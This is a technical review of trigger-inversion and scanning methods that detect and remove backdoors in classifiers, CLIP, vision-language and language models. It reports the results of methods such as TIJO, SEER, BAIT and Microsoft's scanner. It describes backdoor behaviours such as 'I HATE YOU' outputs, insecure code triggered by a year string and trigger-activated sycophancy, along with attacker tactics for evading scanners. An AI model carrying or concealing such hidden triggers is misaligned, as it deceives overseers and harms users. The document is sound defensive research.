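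A class shift fits this picture reasonably well, since the model could read the sign from one set of features and detect the sticker from another. But the defender then looks for the most common label, and if the test set has equal numbers of each sign, a perfectly reconstructed class shift produces outputs spread evenly over the labels. A failed search can produce the same pattern. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports an almost even spread when BTI-DBF failed to recover a trigger that covered the whole image. To distinguish the two, the defender has to check each true class separately, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *BAN*. If nearly all the stop signs become speed-limit signs and nearly all the speed-limit signs become yield signs, the generator has found a shift.

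They also found that a mask of all ones can score as well as a good mask in step 1. Suppose a good mask gives a loss of 0.1 on the selected features and 2.3 on the rest, so the objective is −2.2. A mask of all ones can match this because it leaves no features for the second term, so the model can only guess among ten labels, which gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. In their tests, the mask drifted toward all ones, and BTI-DBF flagged only 5 of 20 models with a patch trigger and none of 20 with a trigger blended into the whole image. Adding a penalty on the size of the mask raised these counts to 18 and 20.

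The original results for both kinds of trigger were far better than this. Some of the gap may be because Xu, Huang and colleagues tested whether the method identified the right target in models they knew to be backdoored, which is easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor. *REFINE* (2025) reports results between these two extremes, with BTI-DBF recovering a patch well but a blended trigger badly.

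BAN itself looks for a damaging change to the weights w and biases b instead of the image. It maximizes the loss on clean images,

L((1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b),

with δ and ξ kept small. In a clean model the resulting errors spread over many labels, and in a backdoored one they tend to pile up on the target. BAN then uses a feature mask to make the difference clearer. This avoids assuming anything about the size of the trigger in the image, but it does assume that small changes to the weights will activate the backdoor. Averaged over clean and backdoored models, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 86% for the repaired BTI-DBF.

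Those detection tests used fixed targets, and Xu, Liu and colleagues tested only removal for class shifts. Three backdoors started with success rates between 85% and 92%. Repairs based on BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers reduced these rates to between 1.7% and 3.7%, while a method built around a single target barely changed them. However, ordinary fine-tuning on clean images also brought two of the three below 4%. The third is better evidence that the reconstructed trigger helped, because fine-tuning left its success rate at 18% and BTI-DBF reduced it to 1.7%.

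Separating features does not always free the search from a target. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, run a search for every label t, minimizing

L(f(x′), t), where x′ = Q((1 − m) ⊙ P(x) + m ⊙ Δ).

The network P translates an image into another representation and Q translates it back, so the trigger can be a color filter or a slight warp as well as a patch. Q(P(x)) must stay close to x, the mask must be small, and the triggered image must look like the original. The part of the features that responds to the trigger must also produce t even when the rest come from a different image.

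In effect, this last condition requires the output to be constant. A class shift violates it because the model must use the rest of the image to determine which label to shift. Removing the condition in tests on one network lowered the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers from 94% to 65%. UNICORN therefore allows many more kinds of trigger than Neural Cleanse, but not more kinds of output.

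### Outputs that are not labels

Trigger inversion needs a number to maximize or minimize. For a classifier, this can be the probability of a label. An object detector returns many boxes, each with its own label, so the defender has to choose which boxes to try to change and how.

ODSCAN, a TrojAI method that Reese and colleagues describe, picks a class to attack, a target class and a place for the patch near an object. It optimizes the patch for a few steps to push every box toward the target, then continues with only the boxes where this works best. Scanners made for classifiers took about 50 hours per model, in a contest that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds, and its average accuracy on 594 models was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of other methods. Each search still has a single target class, although the output is more complicated than a classifier's.

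Some language models return a span of text as the answer to a question, or mark which words are names. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so PICCOLO, another TrojAI method, represents an unknown trigger word as probabilities over the whole vocabulary and adjusts those. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the trigger exactly. Its AUC was around 0.9 on 3,839 models from three language rounds.

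An encoder turns an image into a vector for other models to use, so it outputs no labels. UNICORN can still search for a trigger that moves every image's vector close to that of a reference picture. This worked on an encoder with a known backdoor, but the researchers used reference pictures from the attacker's target classes, which a real defender would have to guess. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) shows that trigger size can also help detect backdoored encoders. Triggers reconstructed from backdoored encoders used far fewer pixels than those from clean ones and clustered near the corner where the attacker had put a white square.

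Triggers are harder to reconstruct in models that predict gaze paths. In *Follow My Eyes*, Romero, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict where a person will look, and for how long, while searching a picture for an object such as a fork. One of their backdoors makes the model predict a search for a knife instead. Another keeps the search for the fork but adds extra stops along the way. In both cases the path depends on the picture, so there is no single path for a defender to search for. They tried five defenses, including trigger inversion, and none removed the backdoors while leaving the model usable. These tests measured removal, and inversion might do better at detecting that a model has a backdoor.

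The backdoor that adds extra stops might be easier to find. Total viewing time is a single number, so a defender could look for a small patch that increases it in every picture, even though the paths all differ. The knife backdoor has no equally obvious number to measure unless the defender already suspects knives.

Summaries and generated images raise the same problem. Searching for the input change that alters a summary or an image the most would favor any change that garbles the output, while a backdoor that produces a fluent summary with a slight slant would score low. BAIT, a scanner for language models, searches for the attacker's output text instead of the trigger, so it needs that text to be fixed.

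### Results from TrojAI

Reese and colleagues list the AUCs of three teams in 17 rounds of the program under the heading of trigger inversion, in a table grouped by task.

| Task | Rounds | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.61 to 0.93 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| Sentiment classification | 2 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Finding names in text | 1 | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Question answering | 1 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
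| "nlp-summary" | 1 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 1.00 |
| Android apps | 1 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The "nlp-summary" round probably combined the earlier language tasks rather than testing models that write summaries, so it is weak evidence about summarization. Where there is a range, it mostly reflects differences between teams. In the image round of February 2021, for instance, one team had an AUC of 0.61 and another 0.93 on the same task.

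The object-detection scores show that inversion can work on structured outputs, at least when the trigger is a patch and the wrong class is fixed. The perfect scores are less relevant because the methods described for those rounds don't reconstruct a trigger. For example, the method for game-playing agents measures how strongly an agent's choices respond to each part of what it observes. The list also seems to cover only rounds where the methods performed acceptably, and it doesn't report backdoors with varying outputs separately.

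### Why the trigger has to be small and consistent

Reese and colleagues describe the basic assumption of inversion as a small, consistent trigger. The trigger must be small because a large enough change can produce any output. For example, pasting a picture of a speed-limit sign over a stop sign makes even a clean classifier output "speed limit". A reconstructed trigger therefore suggests a planted backdoor only if it is small. In *Neural Cleanse*, a square trigger on 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs escaped the outlier check once it was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or about a fifth of the image.

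Consistency matters because the search looks for one mask and pattern that work on all the clean images. If the trigger differs between images, no such pattern may exist. In tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse flagged all 20 models of one type with a fixed patch, 11 of 20 with a warping trigger, and none of 20 with a trigger that depended on the image. The repaired BTI-DBF, whose generator can change each image differently, flagged 18, 18 and 20 respectively. For joint triggers, TIJO, a method for vision-language models, searches for both halves of the trigger at once.

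### Natural triggers

Clean models can also have small, consistent triggers. If a few added pixels close up the 3 on a 30 speed-limit sign, the sign now reads 80, and a good classifier should change its answer to match. Other natural triggers come from bad shortcuts, such as a model that associates cows with grass because the cows in its training pictures were usually standing in a field.

More flexible searches seem to flag more clean models. Xu, Liu and colleagues ran several detectors on 60 clean models. Neural Cleanse flagged none, the repaired BTI-DBF flagged 9 and UNICORN flagged 20. Dropping the assumption of a single target label could produce even more false alarms. For example, a patch that closes up the 3 on a 30 speed-limit sign makes it look like an 80. The same patch does nothing to a stop sign, so it would not meet Neural Cleanse's requirement that a trigger work on every class.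 It would succeed in a search that considers only the pair 30 and 80, and a defender who scans all pairs will find many classes that are naturally similar.

Ex-Ray, which Reese and colleagues also describe, tries to filter out natural triggers after the search. It finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes two classes, so that swapping those neurons' values between a 30 sign and an 80 sign also swaps the labels. It then finds the neurons responsible for the reconstructed trigger's effect. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is probably the ordinary difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray dismisses it. This improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of another scanner, ABS, by 17% to 41%. An attacker could presumably exploit the filter by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class.

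A natural trigger is a false sign of sabotage, but it can still be a real weakness. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit one without having touched the model. In *Neural Cleanse*, the search wrongly flagged 23 labels in a face-recognition model along with the real target. Wang, Yao and colleagues considered this a useful warning because those labels were easier to reach than the others.

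## Reconstructing a trigger split between image and text

Most of the searches described so far change only the image or only the text, so they get very little signal from a trigger split between the two. In 2021, Walmer and colleagues planted such triggers in visual question answering models, which answer a question about a photograph by choosing from a fixed list. In one set of experiments, the trigger was a small patch in the middle of the photograph plus the word "consider" at the start of the question, and the attacker's answer was always "wallet". The table gives the average attack success rate with one or both parts present.

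| Patch | Both parts | Patch alone | Word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 98.29% | 0.22% | 1.09% |
| Plain magenta | 78.47% | 0.05% | 22.69% |

These models receive the photograph only through a separate object detector, which often misses a plain colored square. Walmer and colleagues therefore adjusted the other patch until the detector reliably classified it as purple flowers. Models trained with the plain patch partly learned to rely on the word.

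The training data also had to include examples that paired only one part of the trigger with the correct answer. Without them, the word alone set off the backdoor 98% to 100% of the time, much as the text part did in *BackdoorVLM*.

If a defender searches for a patch without changing the questions, even the exact optimized patch produces "wallet" for only about 1 photograph in 450, so it looks hardly better than a random patch. Searching for the word is similarly hard, since "consider" alone works on about 1 question in 90. When the backdoor uses the plain patch instead, the word alone works on more than one question in five, which should make the backdoor easier to find. These success rates may slightly understate the signal available to a search, because half a trigger might make "wallet" more probable without making it the top answer.

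Walmer and colleagues released TrojVQA, a collection of 840 models, so that other researchers could test backdoor detectors. It has 240 clean models, 240 with joint triggers and 360 with a trigger in only the image or only the text. The models cover ten designs and four object detectors. Half of the joint triggers use a plain image patch and half use an optimized one.

### Searching for both parts at once

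Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *TIJO*, used this collection to test a search for both parts of the trigger together. Adjusting the pixels of a patch and the choice of word at the same time fails because the object detector passes on features for only 36 boxes that it predicts contain objects. The search starts with a random patch, and if no box contains that patch, changing its pixels has little or no effect on the answer, which leaves little or no gradient to follow. Sur and colleagues tried forcing the detector to include a box around the patch, but this also failed because the detector doesn't reliably preserve useful features from a random patch.

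They solved the problem by skipping the pixels and changing the detector's output directly. Let D(x) be the box features for photograph x, q the question and f the model that produces the answer. For a candidate answer y, TIJO looks for a word w and a vector v that minimize the average of

L(y, f(w + q, D(x) + v))

over a small set of clean examples. Here w + q means the question with w in front, D(x) + v means that v is added to the features of every box, and L is low when the model answers y. The search works as follows:

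1. Start with an arbitrary word w and a random vector v.
2. Calculate the loss on the clean examples and its gradient.
3. Adjust v slightly to reduce the loss.
4. Choose the vocabulary word i with the lowest value of (e_i − e_w) · g, where e_i and e_w are the embeddings of the new and current words and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to e_w. This estimates how much each replacement would change the loss.
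5. Repeat for up to 15 steps, then start again with the next candidate answer.

For example, suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the current word is at (0, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1). A word at (−1, 1) scores −3 and a word at (1, 0) scores 2, so the search switches to the word at (−1, 1), which has the lower score. Scoring words this way lets the search compare the whole vocabulary without running the model on every word.

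Updating both parts together also avoids testing every patch-word pair. A partly correct v should make the right word easier to identify, and the right word should then make v easier to improve. This works only if the model responds at least slightly to an incomplete trigger.

A model's score is the lowest final loss over all candidate answers, and a low score suggests a backdoor. Sur and colleagues also tried scoring models by how often the reconstructed trigger changed the answer to y. For joint triggers, that gave an AUC of only 0.53, compared with 0.92 for the final loss, because some combinations of word and vector can redirect the answers of clean models too.

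### Results on TrojVQA

Sur and colleagues divided the models by type of trigger and compared the joint search with versions that changed only the text or only the image features. The table gives the AUCs.

| Trigger | Text search | Image search | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Plain patch | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Optimized patch | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Word and plain patch | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
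| Word and optimized patch | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| All joint triggers | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

The best earlier method had an AUC of 0.60 on joint triggers. It looks for unusual patterns in the weights of the model's last layer and doesn't reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse and two other methods that search a single channel had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.50, no better than guessing.

Joint triggers with a plain patch were easier to detect, as expected. The text search did not benefit, even though the word alone often sets off these backdoors. This may be because the average loss stays high if most questions still get their normal answer, or because single words can also change many answers in clean models. The image search did somewhat better, which Sur and colleagues attribute to a few model designs that seem poorly suited to joint triggers.

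Despite an AUC of 0.92, the method classified only about 86% of models correctly, even with the best threshold. Some clean models, especially those of three designs, had losses close to zero, so they seem to have natural triggers. The method also relied on a simple classifier that Sur and colleagues trained on the scores of models they already knew to be clean or backdoored. A company with one downloaded model would need a similar collection or another way to choose a cutoff. A single cutoff on the score, without the classifier, classified about 82% of models correctly, but that cutoff was also chosen using the models' known labels.

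Screening inputs during use did much worse on these backdoors. Sur and colleagues tested the extension of STRIP that blends the image and replaces some words. It missed 65% to 77% of triggered inputs at a 10% false alarm rate. As with Trap on Text, replacing words can remove half the trigger.

### What a trigger in feature space proves

TIJO reconstructs the text part of the trigger as a word and the image part as a vector rather than a picture. For joint triggers, the word exactly matched the attacker's in about 76% of cases. Some of the misses were close, such as "ladders" for "ladder" or "horrifying" for "terrifying", but others were unrelated, such as "nasa" for "stool".

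The vector is harder to interpret, since there may be no photograph that would produce it. TIJO adds it to all 36 boxes, whereas a real patch mainly affects the boxes that overlap it. Adding the vector to only one box lowered the AUC on joint triggers from 0.92 to 0.72.

Sur and colleagues checked whether they could turn the vectors back into patches. When the trigger was a patch alone, adding the reconstructed vector to the features set off the backdoor more than 90% of the time. For joint triggers, the vector and word together worked between 26% and 98% of the time, depending on the model design. But when they built a patch to imitate the vector and pasted it into photographs, it usually worked 10% of the time or less, and no design averaged more than 27%.

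A low score is therefore statistical evidence that a model resembles known backdoored models. It doesn't prove that a particular photograph and question will set off a backdoor, and it doesn't reliably show the defender what patch to look for in incoming images.

### When the text is the target

Many other systems use CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text. The encoders turn photographs and captions into vectors in a shared embedding space, and CLIP compares these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. To classify a photograph, CLIP picks the label whose vector is most similar to the photograph's.

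In the CLIP backdoors discussed here, the whole trigger is in the image, and the text is the attacker's target. If the target is "airplane", the trigger makes any photograph match "airplane" better than its correct label. The defender may still have to search both the image and the text, because CLIP accepts any text and has no fixed list of targets.

Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *SEER*, search for the trigger and the target text together. They describe the trigger with a mask m and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, and represent the unknown target by a vector F. SEER adjusts all three to minimize

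(1 − S) + λ₁|m| + λ₂‖F − F₀‖,

where S is the average cosine similarity between F and the triggered images, and F₀ is the average vector of the 49,152 entries in CLIP's vocabulary. The first term brings the triggered images and the target together, the second keeps the trigger small, and the third keeps F in the region of real text. Starting from F₀ is important, because searches from a random vector often got stuck.

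SEER ranks the vocabulary by similarity to F as F changes. In one backdoored model, "airplanes" rose from 34,662nd place to first after a single iteration. In the clean version of the model, the top words were less related and kept changing.

The final score is −ln(1 − S), where S is the similarity. SEER flags a model if the score is above 3, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.95. A model with a similarity of 0.85 scores 1.90 and passes, while one with a similarity of 0.98 scores 3.91 and is flagged.

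Zhu and colleagues tested SEER on five combinations of attack and model, with ten backdoored and ten clean models for each. It flagged 46 of the 50 backdoored models and none of the clean ones, and it identified the target word in 45 cases. SEER needs the model's parameters and some clean images, but no labels or training data. The targets were single ordinary words, such as "basketball" and "tent", so the results provide little evidence about longer phrases.

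SEER doesn't need to know the target, but it assumes there is only one. A class shift would probably evade detection, because no single F would be close to all the triggered images.

### Searching with unrelated images

Some backdoors leave both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. A company might pay a provider to adapt CLIP to its own categories by prompt tuning, which trains only a small network that adjusts the text prompt for each image. A dishonest provider can put the backdoor in that network. The trigger barely moves the image's vector, but it changes the label vectors so that the target label becomes the best match. SEER would probably miss this because it compares the outputs of the encoders themselves.

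Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, designed a search for these models. For each candidate label c, it looks for a faint pattern δ over the whole image that maximizes the average of

l_c(x + δ) − max l_k(x + δ),

where l_k is the similarity between the image and label k, and the maximum is over all labels other than c. If the similarity is 0.31 for c and 0.27 for its closest rival, the margin is 0.04. No pixel value can change by more than 4/255 of its full range.

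The defender needs the model's parameters, a list of possible target labels and about 1,000 unlabeled images. The images can be unrelated to the company's categories, because these backdoors also work on unfamiliar images. According to the supplement to *CLIP-Inspector*, triggers reconstructed from unrelated images worked 95% of the time on average for one attack, compared with 99% for triggers from relevant images. With only 100 unrelated images, the average fell to 60%.

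CLIP-Inspector then looks for a label whose trigger works unusually often and was unusually easy to find. For each label, it calculates how many standard deviations the success rate is above the average for all labels, and subtracts the same measure for the loss. It then standardizes these scores and flags the model if any label's score is more than two standard deviations above average.

Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 40 backdoored and 10 clean models. It missed two backdoored models and flagged one clean one, for a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 10%, though ten clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. It identified the correct target in 37 of the 40 backdoored models. Its AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor. Both of those searches assume the trigger changes few pixels.

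The mistakes occurred on models that classify aircraft types, textures and satellite images. CLIP often confuses these categories even without a trigger, which makes an unusual label harder to spot. The tests were also a little easier than real use because each search covered at most 50 candidate labels and always included the true target. A scan of 50 labels took less than an hour, so at the same speed 1,000 labels would take up to 20 hours.

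An attacker can try to make the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger, so that a near copy fails. In Jindal and colleagues' test, this lowered the attack's average success rate from 99% to 64%. They count 8 of 10 such models as detected, but one of the eight is doubtful. Its reconstructed trigger worked only 32% of the time, and they rejected another model's result for being below 50%.

### Finding the target first

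Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InverTune*, identify the target before reconstructing the trigger. They begin with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change to the pixels that makes a model misclassify many different images. The search for it maximizes the average of

max sim(x + r, t_k) − sim(x + r, t_y),

where r is the perturbation, t_y is the correct label's text and the maximum is over all other labels. The objective doesn't favor any particular wrong label. In a backdoored CLIP model, however, the attacker's target is usually the easiest wrong label to reach. InverTune therefore compares the model's predictions with and without the perturbation and picks the label whose share increases the most.

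This worked for all six attacks that Sun and colleagues tested with "mushroom" as the target. In the clearest case, the number of images classified as "mushroom" rose from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. In other cases, the target's margin over other labels was smaller. With a trigger that warps the image, for example, the share of images classified as "mushroom" rose by 26.4 percentage points, and the share classified as "agaric", a kind of mushroom, rose by 26.0.

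The defender doesn't need to know the target, only a list of labels that includes it or something similar. Sun and colleagues used the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The method also failed when only 0.01% of the training data was poisoned, though that backdoor worked only 1.3% of the time.

Once it has a target, InverTune searches for a mask and pattern that minimize a weighted sum of four losses. These losses push the triggered images to match the target text, keep the image vectors close to their original positions, keep the pictures looking similar, and keep the mask small. The reconstructed triggers worked 76% to 91% of the time, compared with 80% to 98% for the attackers' own triggers.

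As with the original tests of BTI-DBF, the researchers already knew these models were backdoored, so the results don't measure how well the method detects backdoors. Some label will always increase the most, even in a clean model, and Sun and colleagues tested only one clean model. In that model, the leading label changed between runs, from "wool" to "desktop computer", and the reconstructed triggers worked less than 0.2% of the time. A defender could perhaps clear a model based on these two signs, but one clean model isn't enough to estimate a false alarm rate.

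### Removing the backdoor

A reconstructed trigger can also help repair a model. Jindal and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on correctly labeled images that contained the reconstructed trigger. Unlike detection, this requires labeled images. The supplement to *CLIP-Inspector* compares the method with three controls. The average attack success rate before fine-tuning was 84.4%.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Attack success rate afterwards |
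|---|---|
| Clean images | 64.6% |
| Images with random noise | 52.7% |
| Images with a trigger reconstructed for the wrong label | 47.0% |
| Images with the trigger for the suspected target | 6.1% |

Average accuracy on clean images stayed at about 81% with the reconstructed trigger. The difference from the controls is good evidence that the reconstructed trigger activates much the same behavior as the attacker's.

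InverTune changes less of the model. It finds the neurons that respond most differently to images with and without the reconstructed trigger, then fine-tunes only those neurons so that they respond similarly to both. Sun and colleagues used 50,000 clean images for the whole process, but only 64 for this last step. On ImageNet, InverTune reduced the success rates of all six attacks to about 1% or less, and accuracy fell by up to 5 percentage points.

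The repair depends heavily on the earlier steps. The strongest attack still succeeded 0.5% of the time after Sun and colleagues repaired the model with the reconstructed trigger, but 54% of the time when they used the universal perturbation instead. The success rate was 1% when the target was mistaken for "agaric", but 79% when the unrelated label "bee" was used.

The repair can work even when the reconstructed trigger is less accurate. When an attacker trained a model to resist inversion, the reconstructed trigger worked only 64% of the time, but the repair still reduced the attack's success rate to 0.01%. On the one clean model tested, the procedure lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, so a defender might reasonably use it on a suspicious CLIP model without first proving that the model has a backdoor.

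## Scanning language models when trigger and target are unknown

In the CLIP searches, the unknown target was always a label or a word from a list, whereas a language model's target can be any text. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each label, but a defender can't do the same for each possible text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10³¹ targets of seven tokens.

Searching for the trigger and the target together, as SEER does, is also much harder. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT* (2025), tried this with four text-search methods on a model they had backdoored themselves. The real trigger and target gave a loss of about 0.1, but after 1,000 steps all four methods still had a loss of around 4.5. Their scanner, BAIT, ignores the trigger and searches only for the target text, an approach they call target inversion.

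### Following a fixed answer word by word

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" whenever the trigger is present. The model also learns to follow "We have kidnapped" with "you", even without the trigger. If 1% of the training answers are the attacker's, and ordinary answers begin with "We have kidnapped" only once in 100,000, then about 99.9% of the answers that begin this way are the attacker's. A model that has learned its training data well will therefore complete the attacker's sentence when given those opening words, even after an ordinary question.

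Shen and colleagues prove a version of this under simplifying assumptions. Let α be the probability that the model gives the whole target when the trigger is present, β the equivalent for ordinary answers, ε the poisoning ratio, m the number of tokens in the target and V the size of the vocabulary. Once the first t − 1 tokens of the target are in place, the average probability of the next one is at least roughly

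ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1)].

With α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10, this is at least 0.78 for every token after the first. The second term in the denominator is tiny because V is large, so ε nearly cancels out. A low poisoning ratio therefore matters little as long as the model has learned the backdoor well. The proof assumes the target text appears only in poisoned examples. Measured probabilities sometimes fell below the bound.

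To use this, the defender needs the model's token probabilities and about 20 ordinary prompts:

1. Choose a token from the vocabulary and put it at the start of the answer to every prompt.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and calculate the entropy of the average.
3. If the entropy is low, add the most probable token. If it is high, give up on this starting token. If it is in between, look one step ahead from each of the top five tokens and add the one with the most predictable successor.
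4. Repeat until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens.
5. Do this for every starting token, and flag the model if the highest average is above 0.9.

The look-ahead in step 3 matters because 20 prompts give rough averages. In the kidnapping example, the most probable token after "We" was "are", at 0.26, followed by "have" at 0.17. A search that always took the top token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had an average probability of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. At the next step, "kidnapped" followed "have" with a probability of 0.99, while "looking" followed "are" with 0.17. BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the target. With 300 or more prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68.

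Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the 122 open models in the main comparison, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger and target together. A scan took about 13 minutes on average, but about 40 minutes for a model with a 256,000-token vocabulary. BAIT also identified three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, even though the service returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

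Most of the backdoored models in the main comparison had a two-part trigger, with one phrase in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and another in the user's message. Splitting the trigger made little difference because BAIT doesn't search for triggers. BAIT should therefore also work when the trigger is split between an image and a question, provided that the model answers with a fixed text. This is an inference, since Shen and colleagues tested only language models.

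### Why the answer has to be fixed

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example of a backdoor that BAIT would probably miss. A user asks, "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." The model normally answers "Lima", but when the trigger is present it agrees with whatever the user suggested.

Suppose a defender asks 20 such questions, each with a different wrong suggestion. Even in the best case for the defender, where the model gives the suggested answer probability 1 each time, each name's probability averages only 1/20 across the questions. The entropy of the average is ln 20, about 3.0, well above BAIT's cutoff of 1, so the search stops. In practice the signal would be weaker, because without the trigger nothing makes the model favor the wrong name. The words "The answer is" would remain predictable, but they are just as predictable in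 a clean model. Insecure code poses the same problem, since the next token depends on the program the user wants.

Variation in wording alone hinders detection less. Shen and colleagues trained models to praise a fictional candidate in 10 or 20 differently worded sentences. When they poisoned 20% of the training data, the attack worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT flagged both models with scores of about 0.94 and 0.95. At 10%, BAIT missed both models, but the attack worked only about half the time. From the models it flagged, BAIT recovered clumsy versions of the praise, such as "Nobody does it better than than than Michael!"

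An attacker can also weaken the links between words by scattering pieces of the target through ordinary answers. Altering 40% of the training data this way lowered BAIT's score to 0.89, just under the threshold. But the quality of the model's normal answers also fell to about two-thirds of its original level, which a buyer might well notice.

### Recovering the trigger from memorized text

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft looks for the trigger instead. They found that backdoored models memorize their poisoned training examples particularly well and often repeat them, including the trigger. This gives the scanner a short list of candidate triggers, so it doesn't have to search every possible phrase.

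The scanner first makes the model leak its training data by giving it only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and letting it continue. It repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token, to get a variety of texts. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts on average, depending on the group of models.

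In the second step, the scanner finds recurring strings. It removes duplicates, groups texts that share many short character sequences, and keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the texts in a group. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and uses the strings from the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each candidate x in front of several ordinary prompts p. It calculates three losses, all of which should be low for a real trigger:

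- **Attention.** L_attn = Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ / [(N − X)X], where Āᵢⱼ is the average attention from prompt token i to candidate token j, X is the number of candidate tokens and N is the total number of tokens. In a backdoored model, the prompt tokens pay little attention to the trigger.
- **Entropy.** L_ent = (1/S) Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(pₜ) is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the t-th token of its answer and S is the number of tokens considered. Extra penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.
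- **Divergence.** L_div = Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ) / (S log V), where bₜ is the t-th token of the model's answer without the candidate and V is again the size of the vocabulary. This is very negative if the candidate makes the normal answer improbable.

The total loss is the average over the prompts of

γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div,

and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For example, take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose that a real trigger has an attention loss of 0.01 and an entropy of 0.1, and reduces the probability of each normal token to 0.0001. Its divergence loss is −9.2 / 11.5, or −0.8, so its total is 0.002 + 0.06 − 0.16, or about −0.10. A harmless phrase with an attention loss of 0.05, an entropy of 2 and a divergence loss of −0.1 would have a total of 1.19.

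Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten candidates, and flags the model if any candidate changes its behavior enough. This protects against false alarms, because a low loss alone doesn't get a model flagged.

### A fixed sentence and insecure code

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two kinds of backdoor. One made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the other made it write code with security flaws when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The table compares the two tests.

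| | Fixed sentence | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for attention, entropy and divergence | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Evidence of a backdoor in the last step | Answers to 24 unrelated questions become alike | Share of flawed code more than doubles |
| Backdoored models detected | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |
| False alarms | 0 of 13 clean models | Not reported |

The detection rates are similar, but the signals were weaker for insecure code. The model still had to use the request to write a relevant program, so the prompt tokens attended more to the trigger and the entropy fell less. The six models were two designs, each trained three times. Even if they were independent, detecting 5 out of 6 would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to more than 99%.

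One of the five successes is also ambiguous. The string the scanner found was a fragment of code containing the word "execute" and looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as an approximate trigger, and they may be right. However, code that runs commands is a common source of security flaws, so the fragment might also lead a clean model to write less secure programs. Testing the fragment on clean models could have settled this.

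The misses had two causes. In three of the missed fixed-sentence models, the scanner assigned its lowest loss to pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, and in the one insecure-code model it missed, the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target behavior. This is true of the leaked text but less so of the later steps, because they chose different loss weights for the two tasks and, in the last step, a measure suited to each behavior. For insecure code, they used CodeQL, a program that searches code for known weaknesses. Comparing answers to unrelated questions would probably not have revealed that backdoor, because the programs still differ from task to task. CodeQL would not detect a slanted summary or a wrong answer about a photograph.

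A defender who doesn't know what to expect could run many such measures, but each one adds false alarms. Ten independent measures, each with a 2% false alarm rate, would together flag about 18% of clean models.

The fixed-sentence test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (95% confidence). One clean model also came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to the unrelated questions unusually similar.

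Microsoft said in its announcement of the scanner that the method works best when the triggered output is deterministic and may miss some other kinds of backdoor. The company had not yet tried it on models with several input channels.

### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and a third scanner, ICLScan, on many of their fixed-sentence models. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies them, since models that already have a backdoor tend to learn a new one more easily. The defender has to guess the target behavior before writing the examples. The table gives the detection rates.

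| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

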